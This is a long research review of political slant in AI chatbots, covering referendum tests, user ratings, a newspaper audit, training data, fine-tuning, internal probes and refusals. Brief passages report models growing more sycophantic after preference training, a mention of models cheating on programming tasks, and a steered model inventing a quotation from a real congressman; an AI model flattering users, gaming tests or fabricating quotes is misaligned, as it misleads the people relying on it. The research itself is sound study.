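Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a bill has costs. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that often votes no will agree with them less. This explanation fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large very well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so general caution cannot fully explain the results.

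Memory is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training data probably included news reports of those results. Barmettler argues that remembering who won would not determine which party a model agrees with. That argument seems incomplete, because parties in the middle tend to be on the winning side, so a model that simply recalled the results would look centrist. Barmettler also compared votes from before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the outcome, but the two models with published figures had only eight later votes each.

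The language of the test greatly affected how some models voted. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian.

### Slant as users perceive it

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models made by eight companies. The participants saw pairs of answers to 30 political questions, without the models' names, and made 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

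*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people rated nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second largest, although Musk had promised unbiased answers. On average, people could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral.

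One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition promotes fairness and shows that life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and users rated it as left-leaning.

The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. Users found the new answers less slanted and better, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans. In its neutral answer on the death penalty, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both sides.

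It is hard to tell from the ratings which part of the answers made the difference. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, so people may have responded partly to caveats and tone. The Google answer also changed the arguments by giving substantial space to the opposing case. A test could separate the two effects by removing the cautious words and keeping the arguments, or the reverse.

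Hall warns that an answer people perceive as neutral may still be factually wrong. Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that models could become more neutral when asked but could not judge bias as the human raters did. This adds to doubts about OpenAI's model-graded test, although model graders have probably improved since early 2025.

### The Washington Post audit

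In June 2026 the Washington Post put similar questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder reported the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

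The Post's results and the public ratings both show OpenAI's models slanting most and Google's least. They differ on DeepSeek, whose earlier models users had rated as neutral. Barmettler had to leave out Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because it kept refusing to vote. When forced-choice studies leave out models that refuse, they can lose some of the most balanced ones, which makes the remaining models look more typical than they are.

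In its system prompt, the Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old, and not to give "the essay" a title. A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeats the experiment on two of the models and removes these instructions in steps. It then drops questions whose supposedly right-wing answer has little support even among Republicans, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory.

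| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The repeat produced figures similar to the Post's when it used the Post's original instructions, so the fall comes from the changed conditions. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument. The word "essay" may also have prompted the models to argue for one side, but the differences for that wording were within the margin of error.

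A two-sided answer can still favour one side, so the post scored the last set of answers again for any such preference. At least some preference for the left, usually a mild one, appeared in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. On a separate measure of overall position, only 11% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing, and 81% of Claude's endorsed neither side.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, graded the answers. One of them agreed with the Post's own labels on 178 of 180 answers. That is reassuring for the simple count of arguments but less so for the finer scores, because a grader with a slight lean of its own might score a slightly left-wing answer as centrist.

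### How much of the lean is an artefact

Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the format of the tests. Her evidence comes from 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", which Llama 3.1 8B completed before and after alignment training. The trained version called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments for and against. Tam reports that all its completions were neutral, including those on Donald Trump and on diversity programmes.

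The sentences are only one kind of open-ended test, run on one small model. Röttger and colleagues included the same model in their writing tasks and got a different result. When the issues were worded neutrally, the model took the same side in at least half of its texts on 100 of the 212 issues. This count alone does not show a partisan lean, because nearly everyone agrees on some of the issues, such as racism and domestic violence.

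For a better test, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. For each policy, they subtracted the share of the models' texts against it from the share in favour, and did the same with voters' answers on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. They opposed the death penalty more strongly than Democratic voters did. The website's visitors were not a random sample of voters, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling. The models were neutral on the ethics of abortion, though, so their lean varied by issue.

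Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 responses to questionnaire statements from 11 models, mostly in free text, and found that the instruction-tuned models also generally leaned left, though GPT-4 was close to the centre. They found that the Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean compared with statements from an established academic survey. The models used the same answer formats for both sets, so the exaggeration came from the statements themselves, and removing the forced choice would not have corrected it.

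For example, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although many people hold both views.

Forced choice does not always produce a left lean either. Barmettler's models leaned left on the questionnaire but came out closest to the centre on real referendums, although both required one-word answers. This suggests that the answer format was not the only cause of the lean.

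Forced choice does not fully explain the left lean, at least in most of the models tested up to mid-2026. But a forced choice or a tight word limit can exaggerate the lean by making a mild preference look like a firm political commitment, and neither can show how balanced the model would have been with more room.

A political lean that a test exaggerates still has some practical importance, because people ask chatbots for one-word answers. Someone who asks GPT-5.5 for a one-sentence verdict will probably get a more one-sided answer than someone who asks the same question and lets it write a page.

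## How training changes a model's political positions

Most chatbots that researchers tested up to mid-2026 lean left to some degree, even on tests that allow balanced answers. The lean could come from the base model's training text, from alignment training, or from both. The best evidence on the cause comes from smaller open models.

### Political content in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of OLMo 3 7B, Pythia 12B and Falcon 2 11B. They chose these models because their pretraining sets do not overlap, so a pattern common to all three can't come from a shared pretraining set.

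The main OLMo 3 set takes up about four terabytes, too much to classify in full. The researchers drew a random sample of about 474,000 English documents from it and smaller samples from the other large sets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them made the final choice when their labels differed. "Neutral" covered every document without an evident slant, including those with no political content.

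| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
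| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The two datasets used for alignment training contain less political text than the others, but their ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text is much higher.

On news articles that people had already rated, the labelling models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the rest neutral. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may therefore be higher. Ceron and colleagues also classified news articles by their outlet's known leaning, which needs no labelling model, and found an imbalance in the same direction in the three pretraining sets they checked.

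Left-leaning documents were more likely to discuss renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights, while right-leaning ones had more about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. An article in favour of wind power can be accurate and still count as left-leaning, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the text is wrong. Ceron and colleagues do not argue that developers should balance the two sides.

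They then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the data's position is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

so 80 documents in favour and 20 against would give 0.6. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in six wordings with twelve sets of instructions, and a score near 1 or −1 meant that it consistently took the same side.

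The models' positions closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining set, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference optimisation. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66, which can't be distinguished from zero with just eight issues. Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

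These correlations are consistent with the training data causing the lean, but they can't establish that it does, and Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim. All six sets lean towards the same side on each issue, and the positions in the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. A model that matches its own training data would therefore match the other sets nearly as well, including ones it was not trained on.

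The base version of OLMo 3 already took the same sides as the finished model, but less strongly, so alignment training did not create the direction of its lean. Some of the apparent strengthening could also come from the model learning to answer the questions as instructed, rather than from a stronger lean. Base models often fail to follow a questionnaire's instructions, and inconsistent answers pull their scores towards zero.

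*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models with their training data on issues from US Supreme Court cases. It found no significant correlation between a model's political lean and that of its post-training data, which casts some doubt on how much those data matter. To test whether they change a model's positions, researchers would need to train the same model on different post-training data.

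### How supervised fine-tuning sets the pattern

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models and fine-tuned each on two different datasets, saving copies of the model during training.

Every copy answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" It answered each question five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates gave three numbers per topic that add up to 1. A model with 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition on immigration would usually avoid taking a side, but would support immigration more often than it opposed it.

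The *drift magnitude* is the change in one of these numbers between two points in training, *t* and *t′*:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

*v*(*T*) holds the three numbers for topic *T*, and *s* is one of the three stances. The *drift time* is the share of training steps that pass before the number for *s* gets close to its highest or lowest value. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of a much larger sample.

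The first dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. The second, Alpaca, contains about 52,000 invented tasks with answers written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither has a political purpose.

Fine-tuning the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca produced different political positions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral score by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral score by only 0.01 but raised the support score by 0.15.

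The models picked up the mix of positions in their training examples. Of the WildChat examples close to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the matching Alpaca examples supported the topic. If most of the examples about immigration are neutral, the model learns to give neutral answers about it.

However, whether "support" is a left-wing position depends on the topic. Supporting abortion rights or action on climate change is usually left-wing, but the topics also include the death penalty and religion, where support would often count as right-wing. Responses in synthetic datasets such as Alpaca tend to be favorable toward whatever the user brings up. A model trained on one could seem progressive on immigration and conservative on the death penalty without having a consistent political leaning.

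A model's positions also depend on where its fine-tuning examples came from. GPT-3.5 had already been through alignment training when it produced the WildChat answers, so a developer who fine-tunes on them passes on some of OpenAI's earlier choices. When supervised fine-tuning sets a model's positions, the model may partly be copying positions that another model learned from human raters.

These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models, although they tested safety rather than politics. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished products. The fine-tuned versions behaved similarly to the finished ones on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming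 tasks. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not hold for other model families or later Gemini models.

### Why preference data usually change little

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation to their fine-tuned models, using two popular collections of preferred and rejected answers. They compared PPO, the older approach, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that does not compare the model with its starting version and mostly stops adjusting it once the preferred answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

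They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback, one of the collections, are less clear-cut. The table gives the change in the model's support score.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The largest of these changes is nearly twice the 0.15 increase in support for immigration from training on Alpaca, which Bhatia and colleagues count as a real effect of fine-tuning. The neutral score also fell in all nine cases, by between 0.05 and 0.24. Ordinary preference data changed the models less than WildChat did, but still made them less neutral.

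The effect is generally small, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections mostly take the same position and differ in length, tone and style. Suppose two answers both favour more immigration, and raters prefer the one with clearer paragraphs. Training on that comparison makes clear paragraphs more likely without rewarding or penalising the position on immigration.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer throughout the other.

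With this collection, DPO changed the smaller Llama model's position on immigration a great deal. Its support score rose by 0.53 when the preferred answers in the training data supported immigration, compared with 0.15 under SimPO and no change under PPO. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make that its main position. DPO measures each answer against the model's starting probabilities, which makes it easier to strengthen a position the model already takes than to reverse it.

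Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's lack of effect to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and they found larger shifts when they weakened the penalty. But their learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. The difference between methods may come partly from this setting, so their ranking is uncertain. The DPO result still shows that preference data can change a model's conclusions when the two answers in each pair clearly disagree.

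This suggests that a developer who wants a neutral model will need more than general data on helpfulness. The training data would also have to include pairs of answers on political topics in which the preferred answer is balanced and the rejected one takes a side.

Even ordinary preference data can make a model more likely to agree with its user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tracked four open models and found that later training made all of them agree more often with a user's stated position.

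### Earlier comparisons of base and finished models

The idea that alignment training moves models to the left dates from 2022 and 2023. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on human feedback often expressed left-leaning views, for example on gun rights. A few months later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) published the best-known study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans.

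The base models' answers were closest to those of people with moderate views and low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's later models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people, a group similar to the raters OpenAI had described. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the base models' pattern, so tuning does not necessarily cause this shift.

The tuned models also did not become better at representing liberals. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread of answers, the base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored lower with liberals, at 0.721, and much lower with very conservative people, at 0.661. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real groups of people are divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of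 over 99%.

This model also wrote the answers in Alpaca. It tended to commit firmly to one option, which may help explain why so few of those answers are neutral.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and five base models. The chat models scored left of centre on nearly every questionnaire. The base models scored close to the middle, but random answers would too. The base models' answers were invalid 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models, and when Rozado checked a sample of the automatic labels for the base models' answers, he agreed with only 56% of them. He calls the base models' results inconclusive. The same problem affects any claim that base models are politically neutral. OLMo 3 gives another reason to doubt that claim, because its base model leaned weakly in the same direction as the finished version.

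Rozado's fine-tuning experiment was more conclusive. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 pieces of left-leaning text and another on about 32,000 pieces of right-leaning text, and each copy's answers on the questionnaires moved toward the politics of its training text. Newer work has found that instruction tuning also commonly makes models choose neutral answers more often; *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports this for three model families.

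One proposed explanation for the left lean is that developers train models to be truthful, and that truthfulness itself favours the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this on reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They compared the scores these models gave to 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

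Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, favoured the left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of base model and four collections of facts from which they had removed the few political items they found. The reward model gave higher scores to left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations. This preference was strongest on topics such as labour unions and energy, and weaker, or even reversed, on taxes and the death penalty.

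Similar wording in false and right-wing statements could have caused this pattern, but a simple model that saw only short runs of words reproduced it on only one of the four datasets. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to the base model as another source.

The test statements could also explain the preference for left-leaning positions. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and if it wrote the left-leaning ones slightly more accurately or carefully, a reward model trained on truth would correctly score them higher. Fulay and colleagues also measured only reward models' scores. The experiments with UltraFeedback suggest that a reward model's preference will affect a chatbot's positions only if the answers the reward model compares differ in political position.

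### A partisan direction inside one model

All these studies evaluate a model by its answers. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside an open model while it processes a prompt. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list.

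A *linear probe* is a simple formula for reading information out of those numbers. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, if the numbers were 3 and 1 and the weights were 0.5 and −1, the total would be 0.5. Researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts something they already know, such as the author's party. Good predictions show that the hidden state contains that information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

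Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted probes to the alignment-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023, labelled by party. At layer 18, the probe gave a Republican tweet a higher score than a Democratic one in about 94% of possible pairs. When Tam asked the model outright which party an author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Some tweets contain no political clue, which lowers the 64.4% figure more than the 94% figure.

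The probe's weights define a direction, ω, in the space of possible hidden states. The score of a hidden state *h* is

$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

with positive scores on the Republican side. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used this direction to compare the model before and after alignment training. In both versions of the model, she scored each of her 84 unfinished sentences, which cover history, science and everyday matters as well as politics.

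| Scores on 84 sentences | Base model | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model scored highest when completing "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", about a conservative think tank, and lowest when completing "The ACLU fights for...", about a civil liberties group. It completed both sentences in the organisation's own voice, referring to the ACLU as "we". The trained model described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions.

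The trained model's scores averaged 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, although Tam found the model's text neutral throughout. To find out what the score was measuring, she used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 entries, called features, and the network could use only 64 of them at a time. Because so few are active at once, a person can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

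Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the leading features and identified five with recognisable political content:

- attacks on Joe Biden
- support for progressive legislation
- Republican opposition to Democratic policies
- crime and inflation
- social justice, including abortion and guns

These five features were active on a few of the 84 sentences in the base model and on none in the trained model.

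The trained model's apparent Republican lean had other causes. About two-thirds of the 0.169 was a constant that the autoencoder had learned from the congressional tweets and added to every sentence. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responded to numbered lists, cited sources and formal language. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists as that feature's strongest examples, so a formal answer with a numbered list scored as slightly Republican whatever its topic.

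### Whether training disconnects political knowledge

Tam concludes that alignment training leaves a model's knowledge of partisanship intact but stops that knowledge from influencing what the model writes. This would explain how a model can recognise a Republican argument and still not make one.

There is good evidence that the knowledge survives training, because Tam found the partisan direction and the five features in the trained model itself. It is less clear whether training changed them, because she did not fit a probe to the base model. For that reason, she cautions against reading the base model's scores as partisan. The range fell from 1.753 to about 0.4, but this comparison uses a scale whose meaning is known only for the trained model. The base model's text did match its scores at the extremes, which gives her reading some support.

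The prompt format could also have narrowed the range. A chat model normally receives a user's message between special markers, and researchers often read the hidden state at the last piece of text. If Tam followed both practices, she read the trained model's hidden state at the same marker for all 84 sentences, but the base model's at a word that varied from sentence to sentence. The trained model's hidden states would then look more alike for reasons unrelated to politics. Tam does not state which format she used or where she read the hidden state. Across the 84 sentences, the trained model used 244 different features and the base model used 706, which fits this explanation as well as hers.

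The five political features became inactive, but this is a small change because Tam names only seven cases in which they were active in the base model, out of a possible 420 (five features on each of 84 sentences). Three of those seven cases involved non-political sentences, about a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

Tam's main evidence that training cuts the connection between the partisan score and the model's text comes from *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model writes. She steered the base and trained models along single features and reports that the partisan score moved by the same amount in both, but only the base model's text became partisan. When she added the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the trained model kept describing their purpose.

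The equal movement of the scores tells us nothing about the models. If *d* is the direction added and α is its strength, the change in the score is

$$(h + \alpha d)\cdot\omega - h\cdot\omega = \alpha\,(d\cdot\omega)$$

The only term that differs between the two versions, the hidden state *h*, cancels out, so the scores would have moved equally in any two models, however they were trained. Tam notes this herself, but she still cites the equal shifts as a sign that the trained model's representations respond to steering.

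The difference in the text shows that the trained model resists steering that easily changes the base model, but this resistance has limits. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same trained model along the whole partisan direction, using 150 prompts, and its text did change. When she pushed it left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer and more effective system. When she pushed it right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the line to a real congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. The effects were uneven, and the model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way she pushed it.

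If training had cut the connection, steering along the whole direction should have had no such effect. The two results are easier to reconcile if training only weakened the connection. At the highest strength Tam used in the later paper, the Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46 and the whole direction moved it by 12, so the single features may have pushed the trained model too little along the partisan direction to change what it wrote. Tam's examples of text in that paper come only from steering with single features. Comparing the two versions' text when steered along the whole direction would test her claim better.

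The model's neutrality may also depend on the prompt's format. In the earlier experiment, the trained model continued the prompt from mid-sentence, while in the later paper it usually started a new answer, as a chatbot would. Even when Tam removed the partisan component completely, the model in the earlier experiment called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", which is hard to reconcile with the uniformly balanced answers in the later paper. Removing the component may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the model may also be neutral mainly when it writes as an assistant. It took sides on many issues when Röttger and colleagues asked it to write essays and blog posts.

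All of this concerns one small model from 2024, whose alignment training included no reinforcement learning. Larger and newer models may store political information differently, and outsiders can't inspect the internals of most leading models. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the general idea some wider support. It studied six open base models and their later versions, and concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

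The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B supports a more modest claim than Tam's, which is that after alignment training the model still distinguishes the parties' language but is much less likely to write in a partisan voice by default. Tam's steering and Rozado's fine-tuning both show that someone who can access a model's internals or retrain it can undo that neutrality.

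## Whether caveats and refusals change the conclusion

Tam's results for Llama 3.1 8B could suggest a stronger claim, that alignment training changes only how an answer looks. According to this *framing-only claim*, a trained model hedges more and declines more often, but any position it does take is the same as before training.

If training adds caveats but keeps the base model's conclusion, a reader can ignore the caveats, and a developer can add them without worrying about the substance. If training also changes the conclusion, some of what looks like politeness is a change of position.

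### Splitting agreement into two parts

To test the claim, researchers can put the same questions to a base model and its trained version, and treat the base model's positions as the reference. Agreement then has two parts:

$$A = c \times m$$

*A* is the share of all questions on which the trained model takes the reference position, *c* is the share on which it takes any position, and *m* is the share of those positions that match the reference. If the framing-only claim is true, *c* can fall but *m* must stay high.

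Suppose a trained model takes the base model's position on 45 out of 100 questions. If it commits to a position on 50 questions, *m* is 45/50, or 0.90, and training has mostly made the model commit less often. If it commits on 90, *m* is 45/90, or 0.50, which is what random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. *A* is 0.45 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model commits less often or has changed its positions.

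Even if the claim is true, *m* will probably not reach 1, because base models often give different answers to the same question. Researchers should therefore also check how often the base model's answers to the same question match each other.

*Whose Side Are You On?* seems at first to offer this kind of test. It asks models whether they support or oppose politicians' posts on X, drawn from a collection covering 23 countries, and also lets them answer that they are neutral or not sure. For three model families, it reports agreement before and after instruction tuning, both with and without the neutral and unsure answers.

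| Base → tuned | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, committed answers only | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 3.1% → 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% | 5.1% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 0% → 11.4% |

Gemma's overall agreement fell by 11 points, but the fall disappears when neutral and unsure answers are excluded. Gemma may have kept its positions and abstained more often, though this result alone does not establish that.

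But "agreement" here means that a model gives the same answer about a post under five wordings of the question, such as whether it agrees with the post, favours it or supports it. The figures don't measure how a tuned model's position differs from its base model's, so a model that supported every post before tuning and opposed every post afterwards would score 100% both times. Dividing the overall figure by the filtered one also doesn't give *c*, because two matching neutral answers may count as agreement.

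In the study, tuning raised the share of neutral answers by 11 to 19 percentage points in all three model families. When the tuned models took a side, they contradicted themselves across wordings of a question no more than the base models did, and Qwen did so noticeably less. Gemma's inconsistency therefore seems to come largely from staying neutral on one wording and taking a side on another, so a small change in the question can determine whether it takes a side.

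### Direct comparisons with the base model

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They gave policy questions from two large surveys of American voters to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had to answer "Support" or "Oppose" as a US voter. With no neutral option, *c* is close to 1 for both versions, so any loss of agreement has to come from *m*.

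The researchers asked every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and kept the most common answer. They placed the models on a scale built from the voters' answers, where lower scores are more Democratic. The average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in the 2022 survey.

The base models scored within about a point of voters who lean towards neither party, except for Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 survey. After tuning, all three scored around −2.75 on that survey. Qwen moved by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. The 2024 survey gave similar results.

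The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. Added caveats can't explain the difference because the answers were one word long, so at least some answers must have changed from liberal to conservative or the reverse.

One objection is that the base models may not have had positions. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model always picked whichever option came first. The three remaining base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. But that check would not detect a model that favours the word "Support" wherever it appears. Since the surveys include both liberal and conservative proposals, such a model could score near the centre without having moderate views. The claim that training changes only framing would then be empty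 for that model, rather than false, because there would be no earlier position to preserve.

The instruction to act as a voter could also have affected the two versions differently. Finished models gave broadly similar answers without it, but the researchers did not test the base models that way.

OLMo 3 took the same sides before and after alignment training, but the models that Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned took different positions depending on their training data. The claim that training changes only the framing of an answer is therefore not a reliable general rule. It may hold for a particular model on a particular topic, but anyone relying on it needs to test that model.

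### The questions a model avoids

Most conversations don't force a choice, so a trained model can leave questions unanswered, and those questions are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a base model takes a position on 100 questions. Its trained version commits on 60 and matches the base model on 57 of them, so *m* is 95%. If the trained model had to answer the other 40, it might match on all of them or none, so the agreement rate across all 100 questions could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

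The missing 40 probably include the topics that neutrality training targets most, such as abortion and immigration. Training is also most likely to have changed the conclusion on those topics, so the 95% could be too high.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how much these gaps can matter. Timoneda asked six AI systems whether abortion should be legal, pressed each twice for a direct answer, and placed the answers on a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, while the other five refused 76% to 100% of the time.

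Scoring refusals as 5, the midpoint of the scale, makes Grok 4.3 look centrist because it refused 85% of the time. When it did take a position, though, its average score was always on the restrictive side, ranging from about 0 to 4 depending on the user's politics. These few answers may not show what it would have said in the cases it refused.

Timoneda also calculated how far the refused answers could change his estimates of how much each system adapts to its user. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was 0.79 points for each step in the user's politics, and the most extreme assumptions about the refused answers gave a range of 0.32 to 1.08. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused 76% of the time, the estimate was 1.53 and the range was −2.04 to 2.76, so the refused answers could have reversed the result.

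A common remedy is to compare only the items a model answers under every condition. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does this to test whether a user's stated ideology affects a model's answers, and keeps about 78% of the items for Claude Haiku 5.5. This prevents a change in which questions the model answers from being mistaken for a change in its position, but the result doesn't cover the remaining 22% or so.

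A model may answer some of the questions it avoided if they are asked in another format. Barmettler found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the Swiss ballot questions in their short German form but only 13% when it had the full context. In Romansh it refused 54%. Researchers could ask the avoided questions in a longer form, although the added context might change the model's vote.

### Caveats on one side only

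Even when a model keeps the same position, a caveat can change the substance of its answer. The caveat can appear on only one side of a dispute, weaken a claim that the evidence supports, replace the answer, or change what the reader concludes.

Suppose one user asks a model for an essay in favour of compulsory voting and another asks for one against it. The model writes two equally good essays but ends only the first with "critics dispute much of this evidence". This caveat gives only the first user a reason to doubt the essay's argument, and neither user would notice the difference because each sees only one essay.

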